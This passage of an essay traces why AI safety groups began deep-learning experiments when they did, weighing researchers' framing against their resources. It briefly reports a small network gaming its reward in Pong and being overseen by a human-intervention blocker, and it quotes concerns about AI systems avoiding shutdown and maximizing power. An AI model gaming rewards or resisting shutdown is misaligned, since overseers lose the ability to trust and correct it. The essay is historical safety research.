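In Pong, collecting 120 examples took 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. If the system had already learned to avoid the danger, catastrophes would have been much rarer. With ρ at 100,000 instead of 166, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

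If only a lack of resources had held back researchers who thought of AI in terms of utility maximizers, we would expect them to run an experiment like this once they had some. A small network gamed its reward in the way Bostrom had warned a powerful one might, and two of the researchers did all the human monitoring themselves. The Blocker for Pong had only two hidden layers of ten units each. Free software from OpenAI supplied the games and much of the learning code.

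The Future of Life Institute's 2015 program and FHI funded the Oxford team's work, so one team in that program turned to deep learning within the expected one to three years. OpenAI published its experiment 18 months after it was founded, CHAI published its February 2018 paper 17 months after its grant, and the Oxford team published about 22 months after most of the 2015 projects were due to start. These groups had different ideas but moved at nearly the same speed once they had money. The free software and AlphaGo arrived in the same period, though, and either could explain the timing.

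Human intervention has since become a robotics topic. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) cites the Oxford experiment, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an agent to decide when to interrupt a learning robot, what to do instead and when to hand back control, with a person as the last safeguard. Roboticists want robots that learn without breaking things, whether or not they have a theory of superintelligence.

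### Taking neural networks seriously without funding

In 2015 Jacob Cannell argued on LessWrong that people would build advanced AI from neural networks. His article, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, attributed the forum's doubts to a view that its founding essays took from evolutionary psychologists, that the mind is a collection of specialized programs. Anyone who believes that will not expect a simple learning method to produce general intelligence.

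Cannell thought that nearly everything in the mind is learned. He cited an experiment in which scientists rewired young ferrets' brains to send signals from the eyes to the region that normally handles sound, and that region learned to see. He also pointed to blind people who navigate by echoes using brain regions outside the hearing system, and to the success of deep learning on images, speech and Atari games. He called the combination of simple networks and general learning perhaps the only viable path to advanced AI.

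Because he thought a mind is mostly a product of its training, he concluded that the natural way to make an AI system safe was to control its training. He proposed raising AI systems in virtual worlds, beginning with worlds that contain no computers, and promoting the designs that behaved well to more realistic ones. The systems would not know they were in a simulation, and their makers would keep searchable logs of their thoughts. He had suggested the hidden simulation about five years earlier, before AlexNet.

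Cannell, who had no research grant, held the trained-network picture within the safety community before the delay began, and he seems to have published no safety experiments on it. This fits the resource explanation only weakly, because he was writing for a forum and had no particular reason to produce papers. No individual could have afforded his virtual worlds, but a smaller test was affordable, since he estimated that a single graphics processor could train a network of about 10 million neurons. We don't know whether he considered running one.

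The cell for people with the trained-network picture and modest resources is nearly empty. With more cases, it would be as useful as CHAI's, because the framing explanation predicts early experiments there and the resource explanation predicts none. Finding five or ten more people like Cannell and checking what they tried would improve the comparison more than adding another company.

### Researchers without the maximizer framing

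Two other communities worked on harms from machine learning without picturing AI as a utility maximizer. Researchers on adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that fool a network, were experimenting on deep networks by 2013. Researchers on fairness ask whether automated decisions treat groups of people unequally, and much of their early work dealt with simpler statistical models because lenders and courts used those. Both communities had problems they could measure immediately, and both worked mainly in universities and companies that already paid for students and computers. Because they differed from MIRI in their ideas, problems and resources, their speed can't be attributed to any one of these.

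### Moving one group changes the verdict

The table can be scored by the share of groups in each cell that had published a safety experiment on a deep network by the end of 2017. The share is 50% for the maximizer framing with modest resources (FHI had published one and MIRI had not), 0% for CHAI, 0% for Cannell, and 100% for the two companies.

Replacing the maximizer framing with the trained-network picture then lowers the share by 50 points among poor groups and raises it by 100 among rich ones, for an average gain of 25. Adding resources lowers it by 50 points for groups with the maximizer framing and raises it by 100 for the others, which also averages 25. The result is a tie, and reclassifying a single group breaks it:

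| Change to the table | Average effect of framing | Average effect of resources |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 |
| FHI moves to the trained-network picture | 75 | 25 |
| FHI moves to ample resources | 25 | 75 |
| DeepMind moves to the maximizer framing | 0 | 50 |
| Deadline moves to the end of 2018 | −25 | 75 |

Each change is defensible. Saunders and colleagues wrote that deep learning and reinforcement learning were likely to be key components of future AI, so they pictured it as a trained network, even if their institute's director pictured it differently. They also had a grant, free software and comments from Jan Leike, a co-author of the human-preferences paper, so they had better resources than one would expect from their institute's size. DeepMind could easily belong with the maximizers, given Legg's earlier work with Marcus Hutter. And a deadline of 2017 only just excludes CHAI's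 paper of February 2018.

### Few groups, and connected ones

Even with every group in the right cell, the pattern could be due to chance. Three of the six groups had published by the end of 2017. If ideas and resources made no difference, OpenAI and DeepMind would both be among those three 20% of the time, because four of the 20 ways to pick three groups out of six include both. But the two companies published one paper between them, so it's fairer to count them as a single case. Two of five cases had then published, and the companies would be one of the two 40% of the time.

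OpenAI began at the end of 2015 and CHAI in August 2016, so neither existed for most of the delay. The comparison is therefore mainly limited to the years 2016 to 2018, when the turn was already under way.

Selection is a more serious problem, because researchers and groups chose each other. Paul Christiano was at Berkeley when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and he was at OpenAI by the spring of 2017. He had received a small grant for related work in 2015. He brought the idea for the human-preferences paper with him, but it had led to essays before he had OpenAI's engineers, so we can't credit the paper to the idea alone or to OpenAI's money alone.

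His move is also the closest case here to giving one person more resources while his ideas stayed the same, and the experiment did come after he gained those resources. But AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol in the meantime, so his expectations may have changed too.

Selection could also explain why there are so few cases like Cannell's. Suppose ten people held the trained-network picture in 2015, and four of them were good at training networks. If the companies hired all four, every researcher with this picture in a rich group would run experiments and nobody outside would. Resources would then seem to explain the difference, even if the four would have run the same experiments without being hired.

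Funders also choose whom to support partly for their ideas. Open Philanthropy backed Russell partly because he seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior academic it knew of, so CHAI was well funded partly because of its founder's ideas. People moved between the theoretical groups and the experimental ones. Russell reports that Andrew Critch developed a proof at MIRI about cooperation between programs and took it through peer review at CHAI. Rohin Shah gave up programming-language theory to join CHAI in 2017, and by 2020 he had accepted a job at DeepMind.

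Ideas spread between groups even when researchers didn't move between them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a DeepMind research plan, drew on MIRI's agendas as well as on *Concrete Problems* and Christiano's work. It proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent to maximize it, which combined a maximizer with a trained network. In August 2018 CHAI reported on a weekend workshop for its research interns and MIRI's. Russell was on MIRI's advisory board, and CHAI's own annual workshop grew from 30 people in 2017 to 150 in 2020. A little over half of the 2020 participants said it had led them to change their work significantly. That figure comes from CHAI's own survey, but even half of it would be a lot of influence.

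When groups influence each other, the differences between them shrink, so comparing them understates the effect of ideas. The comparison can also lead researchers to credit one group with an experiment that others made possible. For example, the Oxford team cited both *Concrete Problems* and the human-preferences paper, and used OpenAI's code.

### What "framing" leaves out

Sorting groups into two pictures of AI is also too crude. Russell presents CHAI's theory as a rejection of what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine has a fixed and known objective. On that definition CHAI abandoned the old framing in 2016, yet its robots still maximize. Cannell defined his learning machine by a learning method, some built-in assumptions and "an initial utility function", so he was a maximizer theorist as well. Three narrower questions describe the groups better:

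| | Does the machine maximize something? | Where does the goal come from? | Will deep learning be important? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2014 | Yes | Its designers, or examples they provide | The agenda doesn't depend on it |
| CHAI, 2016 | Yes | Human behaviour | The theory doesn't depend on it |
| Cannell, 2015 | Yes | A simple starting goal, reshaped by training | Yes |
| FHI experiment, 2017 | Yes | A game score and a person's interventions | Probably |
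| OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | Yes | Human feedback | Likely enough to prepare for |

The answers about maximizing are all the same, so they can't explain why some groups began experiments before others. Expectations about deep learning match the dates much better. The groups that expected deep learning to be important had published by July 2017, apart from Cannell, who had no laboratory. The groups whose theories didn't depend on it published later or not at all.

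This suggests that doubt about deep learning, or indifference to it, delayed researchers more than the idea of a maximizer did. Such doubt appeared on LessWrong in 2015, in an objection that didn't involve utility functions. One reader replied to Cannell that deep learning needed enormous sets of examples, or days of simulated play, to learn what people pick up from far less, and that it probably offered little insight into the brain.

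## What participants remember and what they wrote at the time

Comparing groups suggests that doubt about deep learning delayed safety researchers more than picturing AI as a maximizer did. To check this, we need to know what particular people believed in particular years. Some have since explained themselves at length, and these retrospective accounts usually address the question directly. Documents from 2008 or 2013 seldom do, because nobody was trying to explain a delay yet, but later events can't have influenced them.

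### Three people look back

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who has long argued that neural networks improve as they get bigger, described the mood of the late 2000s in a 2023 LessWrong comment. He was interested in neural networks then because he thought it obvious that what works in human brains could work in machines. But success seemed extremely far off, and he finds it hard to convey how universal that feeling was. He remembers everyone misjudging the timing except Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and says about half of Legg's confidence came from neuroscience discoveries that turned out to matter little.

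One reader remembered more promise in a lecture that Geoffrey Hinton gave at Google in 2007. Hinton described a network whose layers narrowed to a few dozen units and then widened again. It learned to reproduce unlabelled images of handwritten characters through that narrow middle, and a small ordinary network then matched the middle units to the right characters. The reader recalled this as the first leap of its kind in decades.

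Branwen's account is mostly about 2008, so it does more to explain why AlexNet surprised safety researchers than what they did in the next four years. He also insists that Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work, and says Yudkowsky's main objection was that nobody could see inside a network well enough to trust it with great power. That objection could have kept Yudkowsky away from neural networks even if he had known they would succeed.

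Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, went further in late 2025, though he stressed that he couldn't speak for Yudkowsky. He wrote that the choice between deep learning and symbolic AI (programs that reason with rules and symbols people have written down) was never decisive for Yudkowsky. Some of Yudkowsky's guesses about which would work were wrong, but his argument for the danger didn't depend on them, because any system powerful enough to do what people want would be very hard to give the right goals. By Sabien's account, deep learning made matters worse, because people grow neural networks rather than designing them.

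Sabien was answering critics who said that Yudkowsky had missed deep learning and never explained his change of mind. But his defence supports the framing explanation. If the kind of machine made no difference to the argument, someone who accepted the argument in 2013 had little reason to study one kind in particular. If the critics are right that Yudkowsky expected another technology to win, the delay looks more like the result of a mistaken forecast.

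David Krueger, the professor who thinks that usefulness drew most researchers to alignment, was unusual in 2013 as a deep learning student who already worried about human extinction. In his newsletter, The Real AI, he recalls a 2009 summer program where a professor spent five minutes on neural networks and concluded that they didn't work. In late 2012 he took Hinton's online course and watched a network invent plausible new words. He had thought human-like AI was probably at least a century away, but now it seemed more like a couple of decades.

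In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, which he considers about the best place in the world for deep learning at the time. He expected that his new colleagues would have good reasons not to worry, would be looking forward to machines replacing people, or wouldn't really have thought about the question, and he found that most of them hadn't thought about it.

Krueger was worried about AI risk, had the training and worked in a leading laboratory, but he recalls spending those years learning basic programming skills and arguing with people. Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors and now an advocate for addressing these risks, attributed the concerns to people reading too much science fiction. A master's student can't easily use a laboratory's time on a problem his supervisor dismisses, so other researchers' disapproval could have prevented experiments even when ideas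 and equipment were available.

Part of this account can be checked against an email that Krueger reproduces, in which he first disagreed with Bengio in front of the whole research group. He sent it around early 2015, during an argument over the Future of Life Institute's first open letter, and it drew 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In the email, Krueger agreed more with the alarmists than with their critics. He wanted a radical refocusing of research on the risks, and thought political change was an even bigger priority. He quoted a passage about machines that would avoid being switched off, and described the open problem as how to create goal-directed AIs that don't seek to maximize their power and survival.

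In 2015 a deep learning student described the danger in much the same terms as MIRI, and his email didn't propose an experiment on a network. The email is good evidence of his views after *Superintelligence* had made the subject familiar. It can't confirm that he went to Montreal two years earlier out of fear of extinction. That claim rests on his memory.

### A memory checked against the record

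Yarrow Bouchard (2023), in *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?*, asked LessWrong readers to explain a contrast. In 2008 Yudkowsky had mocked people who presented neural networks as a revolutionary new idea. In a 2023 TED talk he described modern AI systems as giant, inscrutable matrices, and guessed that something smarter than humanity was zero to two major breakthroughs away. Bouchard remembered a Facebook discussion from between those dates that seemed to help, and described it several times over the next two years:

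| When Bouchard wrote | Date of the discussion | Yudkowsky's view, as remembered |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 2014 to 2017 | Neural networks were not the best road to general AI. He perhaps leaned toward symbolic AI, but Bouchard remembered this part "less clearly" |
| 2025 | In or around 2017 | Deep learning would not lead to general AI, and symbolic AI would |
| Late 2025 | 2015 or 2016 | Symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to general AI |

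By 2025, the part that was uncertain in the 2023 version was stated without qualification. When another reader said the claim was made up, Bouchard insisted it was true. A different reader then asked whether Bouchard could find the original discussion.

Bouchard did look, and on 18 January 2026 added notes to the 2025 comments. In them, Bouchard dated the exchanges to around 2016 to 2018 and named a second participant from MIRI, Rob Bensinger, whom the earlier versions had left out. Bouchard had misremembered important details and asked readers to treat the recollections as unreliable. That correction covers the whole memory, so it gives no reason to keep the part about deep learning while dropping the part about symbolic AI. Bouchard has also described what the old comments contained, but a historian should work from the comments themselves.

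Such a mistake could easily happen. One commenter pointed out that "good old-fashioned AI", a common name for symbolic AI, sometimes means a narrow kind of logical deduction and sometimes everything except deep learning, including evolutionary methods and programs that write programs. If Yudkowsky had said only that he doubted deep learning, a listener could have assumed he favored symbolic AI. That explanation is a guess, but the correction is unusually good evidence that memories in this debate can be unreliable, because Bouchard held the memory firmly, repeated it in public and had no obvious reason to invent it.

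People can still disagree about a prediction after checking the original text. Yudkowsky has written that the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted human-level AI for 2010. A commenter checked the book and found a section headed "human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. But the book also has a graph with separate dates for when a supercomputer and a personal computer would match the brain, and another reader thought the graph left Moravec's meaning unclear.

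### What research on memory would lead us to expect

In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects people's judgment of the past. He gave volunteers a short description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. People who weren't told the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average. People who were told that the British had won, and had to judge from the description alone how likely this had been, put it at about 57%. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, they still gave the reported outcome too high a probability.

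A second experiment, with Ruth Beyth, tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of various events. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the chances they had given to events they believed had happened.

Organizations' leaders can also misremember the past. In 1992 Brian Golden compared chief executives' accounts of the strategy their organizations had followed two years earlier with what they had reported at the time, and 58% of the accounts didn't match. C. Chet Miller, Laura Cardinal and William Glick replied in 1997 that Golden's measure of strategy was crude, so some of the mismatch could have been noise in the original answers. They found that retrospective reports could be reasonably reliable if researchers asked better questions. A historian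 of AI safety would therefore do better to ask whether MIRI ever advertised for a machine learning engineer than what its strategy was. Most of the events this report covers happened more than ten years ago, over five times the gap in Golden's study.

Hindsight makes people remember having expected what happened. Krueger remembers realizing in 2012 that deep learning would be important, which is the kind of memory hindsight would produce, though he did act on that judgment by moving to Montreal. Branwen remembers thinking that success was a long way off, a memory that hindsight would tend to weaken. But people who were wrong may also find it comforting to remember that nearly everyone was, so the two influences partly cancel out.

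In a 2021 conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it reached human level. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any particular predictions and said that his view of the future didn't require him to know such things. He wasn't claiming foresight, but without such predictions, his expectations about neural networks have to be pieced together from remarks he made for other purposes.

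### How neural network researchers remembered *Perceptrons*

Neural networks had an earlier decline, and its participants also disagreed about whether arguments or resources caused it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what simple networks can't do. The best-known case is a single unit that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose the unit multiplies the inputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold *t*:

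- With both inputs off the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* is at least 0.
- With one input on the unit must switch on, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are each greater than *t*.
- With both on, the total *w*₁ + *w*₂ is therefore greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit switches on when it should stay off.

No choice of weights works. An extra layer of units solves the problem, but in 1969 researchers had no widely known way to train one, and Minsky and Papert suspected that extra layers wouldn't help much in general.

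In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran used publications and interviews with participants to test the popular story that the book killed neural network research for more than a decade. He found that neural network researchers already knew about many of the limits and had been struggling to train networks with several layers. By then symbolic AI was an established field with its own funding and authority. Olazaran argued that this was why people read the proofs as showing that the whole approach was hopeless, although the proofs covered only certain simple networks. After neural networks revived in the 1980s, researchers rewrote the history of the dispute again.

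The popular version is a framing explanation, in which an argument persuaded people to stop. Olazaran gives more weight to institutions and money. Papert's account combined the two. In 1988 he acknowledged some hostility behind the book, and said that he and Minsky had been driven partly by seeing money and effort go to waste on neural networks.

People who say agent foundations held back AI safety often work on the method that won, as do people who tell the popular version of the *Perceptrons* story. They may still be right. Olazaran could check the *Perceptrons* story because he had witnesses from both sides and papers written before the outcome was known. AI safety has plenty of both, but nobody has yet interviewed its participants systematically and compared their answers with the documents.

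The old quarrel over neural networks also reached the early safety community. Under one of Yudkowsky's posts from about 2008, a commenter using the name Marvin Minsky defended *Perceptrons*, and Yudkowsky replied that he was no fan of neurons.

### Tests for a single piece of evidence

Political scientists who study a single case, such as the outbreak of a war, can use process tracing. They work out what evidence each explanation would have left behind, then look for it. Stephen Van Evera's 1997 guide for political science students distinguishes tests of an explanation by how much passing or failing them should change our minds.

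In a hoop test, the evidence must be there if the explanation is true. Suppose a murderer must have been in town on the day of the murder, and an innocent suspect had a 50% chance of being there. Learning that the suspect was in town only doubles the odds of guilt, but learning that they were elsewhere proves their innocence. In a smoking-gun test, finding the evidence strongly supports the explanation, but not finding it weakens the explanation only slightly. Suppose one murderer in five is caught holding a smoking gun, compared with one innocent person in a hundred. Finding the suspect with the gun multiplies the odds of guilt by 20, while finding no gun multiplies them by about 0.8.

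The multiplier is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by its probability if the explanation is false. Documents from the late turn rarely give a multiplier near 20, because most of them fit more than one explanation.

### Yudkowsky in 2008

Yudkowsky's post *Logical or Connectionist AI?* is usually cited as evidence that he rejected neural networks. In it he pointed out that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years, and complained that people still promoted them as new and revolutionary. But he was just as critical of good old-fashioned AI, writing that it would never become generally intelligent, even on a moon-sized computer.

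Someone who expected symbolic AI to succeed would not have written this, so the claim that he held that view in 2008 fails a hoop test. He could have changed his mind by 2016, but Bouchard has withdrawn the recollection that supported this.

He also described a robot he admired, which ran on a network of about 20 neurons. Its builders had designed the network from a detailed study of biology. Each neuron had its own name and equation, and the builders knew how the network worked. Yudkowsky evidently cared less about whether a system used neurons or logic than about whether people understood what they had built. In another post from the period, he wrote that an ordinary trained network resembled a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim.

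A defender of Yudkowsky argued that people excited about neural networks in 2007 didn't have the modern kind in mind, and that Yudkowsky was mainly mocking careless thinking. A critic replied that Yudkowsky's posts still read as if he didn't expect trained networks to succeed, and the defender accepted that they count against Yudkowsky's judgment of what would work. So Yudkowsky did doubt deep learning at least four years before AlexNet.

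His chapter in a 2008 book on global risks gives a different reason. It argues that neural networks are opaque and hard to make less so, and that the people who developed them hadn't been thinking about the long-term problems of Friendly AI. Evolutionary programming had a similar fault, since it produces code that works in testing but may also do something else. The Friendly AI he proposed had to improve itself repeatedly while precisely preserving a stable target. He used this maximizer picture to rule out the methods that later succeeded.

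This passage comes closest to proving the framing explanation, because a group that only lacked engineers would have had little reason to write it. Yudkowsky described a nightmare in which the world is stuck with mature, powerful and public AI techniques that can't produce Friendly AI. He took this as a reason to build on something else, though another researcher might have taken it as a reason to study those techniques early, in case the nightmare came true. But he was one person writing before deep learning had succeeded at anything important, and he was discussing how to build a safe AI rather than which experiments to run.

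### The 2013 conversation and the 2015 account

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Steinhardt was then a doctoral student in machine learning at Stanford, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher there. Karnofsky asked who was doing what, and heard about open problems and mathematics workshops. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript before publishing it in January 2014, so it's a more reliable record of the topics than of anyone's exact words.

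The guest list matters as much as the plans. Less than three years later, Steinhardt and Amodei were two of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A third, Paul Christiano, was working on a logic paper for MIRI at the time of the meeting. The resource explanation fails a hoop test if it means that MIRI didn't know anybody in machine learning, but it survives if it means that MIRI couldn't have hired such people, because friendly critics may come to a meeting and still turn down a job.

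Amodei's opinions in 2013 also complicate the framing explanation. Branwen paraphrases him as thinking that neural networks wouldn't tend to have goals of their own, or that people could easily align them if they did. In this paraphrase, Amodei thought the networks could be confined to answering questions and would look things up in databases in a way that people could follow. Branwen was arguing that these opinions had aged badly, so he may have stated them more starkly than Amodei did.

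If the paraphrase is roughly right, Amodei had already dropped the maximizer picture and still had no reason to run safety experiments, because he saw less of a problem to study. The framing explanation predicts that people with a different picture would have started earlier. But it seems they also had to be worried about AI, and in 2013 many of the people who were worried had become so because of arguments about maximizers.

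MIRI gave the clearest reason for not working on deep learning in its July 2015 account of its approach, which called deep learning a powerful and exciting tool for problems other than the ones MIRI was working on. Anyone who thinks MIRI had overlooked deep learning has to explain this statement. A remark that MIRI would experiment on networks if it could find the staff would have been strong evidence for the resource explanation. MIRI instead expected new researchers to work on its existing problems, but the absence of such a remark weakens that explanation only slightly.

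| Evidence | Claim under test | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2008 post | He expected symbolic AI to succeed | Hoop | Fails for 2008 |
| Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter | His picture of AI turned him against neural networks | Smoking gun | Mostly passes, for one person |
| 2013 conversation | MIRI knew nobody in machine learning | Hoop | Fails |
| 2015 account | MIRI had overlooked deep learning | Hoop | Fails |
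| 2015 account | MIRI lacked only engineers | Smoking gun | Not found, which proves little |
| Krueger's memories and email | Worry and training were enough to produce experiments | Hoop | Seems to fail, though he was only a student |

### One update with declared numbers

We can use Bayes' rule to combine such tests if we estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation. Here we apply it to one narrow question: what would have been enough on its own to get MIRI running experiments on neural networks by 2014? The candidates are a different picture of AI, confidence in deep learning, and a couple of engineers with the money to pay them. Each starts with a probability of one third. The other numbers below are judgments, and readers can replace them with their own.

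Yudkowsky's two pieces from 2008 count as one item of evidence. The same person wrote both at roughly the same time, so anyone who had read the first would have expected much of the second.

| Probability of finding the evidence | Picture of AI | Confidence in deep learning | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2008 statements | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| MIRI's 2015 account, taken alone | 80% | 20% | 40% |
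| MIRI's 2015 account, given the 2008 statements | 90% | 40% | 70% |

The 2015 account gets a low figure under "confidence in deep learning" because an institute that doubted the technology probably would not have called it powerful and exciting.

If the 2008 and 2015 statements were independent, we would multiply the first two rows, which gives 0.48 for the "picture of AI" answer, 0.06 for confidence and 0.08 for engineers. Dividing each by their total of 0.62 would give probabilities of 77%, 10% and 13%.

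But they aren't independent. Nate Soares wrote the 2015 account as head of an institute that Yudkowsky had founded, and he knew Yudkowsky's arguments well. An institute that had said such things in 2008 would be likely to repeat them in 2015 whatever was holding it back. So the third row should replace the second, which makes the products 0.54, 0.12 and 0.14. The probability of the "picture of AI" answer falls to 68%, with 15% for confidence and 18% for engineers.

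Suppose someone found a 2013 advertisement in which MIRI sought a machine learning engineer, with a note that nobody suitable had applied. The chance of such a find might be 50% if a shortage of engineers was the obstacle, and 10% under either of the other answers. The probability of the engineer explanation would then rise to 51%, and that of the picture of AI would drop to 40%. This one document of a different kind would outweigh both statements, whereas ten more essays by Yudkowsky repeating his reasons would hardly change the probabilities.

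The calculation also assumes that exactly one change would have been enough. If MIRI needed both engineers and a different picture, none of the three answers is right, and adding more evidence to the calculation would not reveal this.

### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

All of this evidence consists of reasons people gave, and people can be sincerely mistaken about their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had made any difference.

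A researcher's choice of subject takes longer and involves more thought, so the comparison is limited. But a mathematician at an institute with little money would naturally find mathematical problems interesting and, having chosen them, could find good arguments that they were also the most important, and would believe those arguments. MIRI's rule of working on problems it couldn't solve even with unlimited computing power could have arisen this way, though it is also a good rule.

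Stated reasons also depend on the audience. MIRI's 2015 account was part of a fundraising drive, and an institute is unlikely to tell donors that it does theory because it couldn't hire anyone to do experiments. Applicants for a machine learning grant would have the opposite incentive.

Secrecy can also make the written record misleading. Yudkowsky's defender thought that Yudkowsky would probably have kept quiet if he had foreseen the power of modern networks, because he feared that such systems would be hard to align. In that case, his public doubts tell us little about what he expected. The critic answered that mocking neural networks was an odd way to keep a secret, since saying nothing would have been safer and more honest. Yudkowsky could also have published the prediction in code and revealed its meaning years later. No such prediction has come to light, and he doesn't claim to have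 made one, so the simplest reading is that he meant what he wrote.

People's actions when their circumstances changed are a better test of their stated reasons than how often they repeated them. MIRI's strategy updates of 2016 and 2017 are useful here because its leaders' expectations about AI and its choice of staff changed at about the same time. Private papers from 2012 to 2015 would be even more useful because they would show the alternatives that MIRI considered and gave up, which it had no reason to mention in its public essays.
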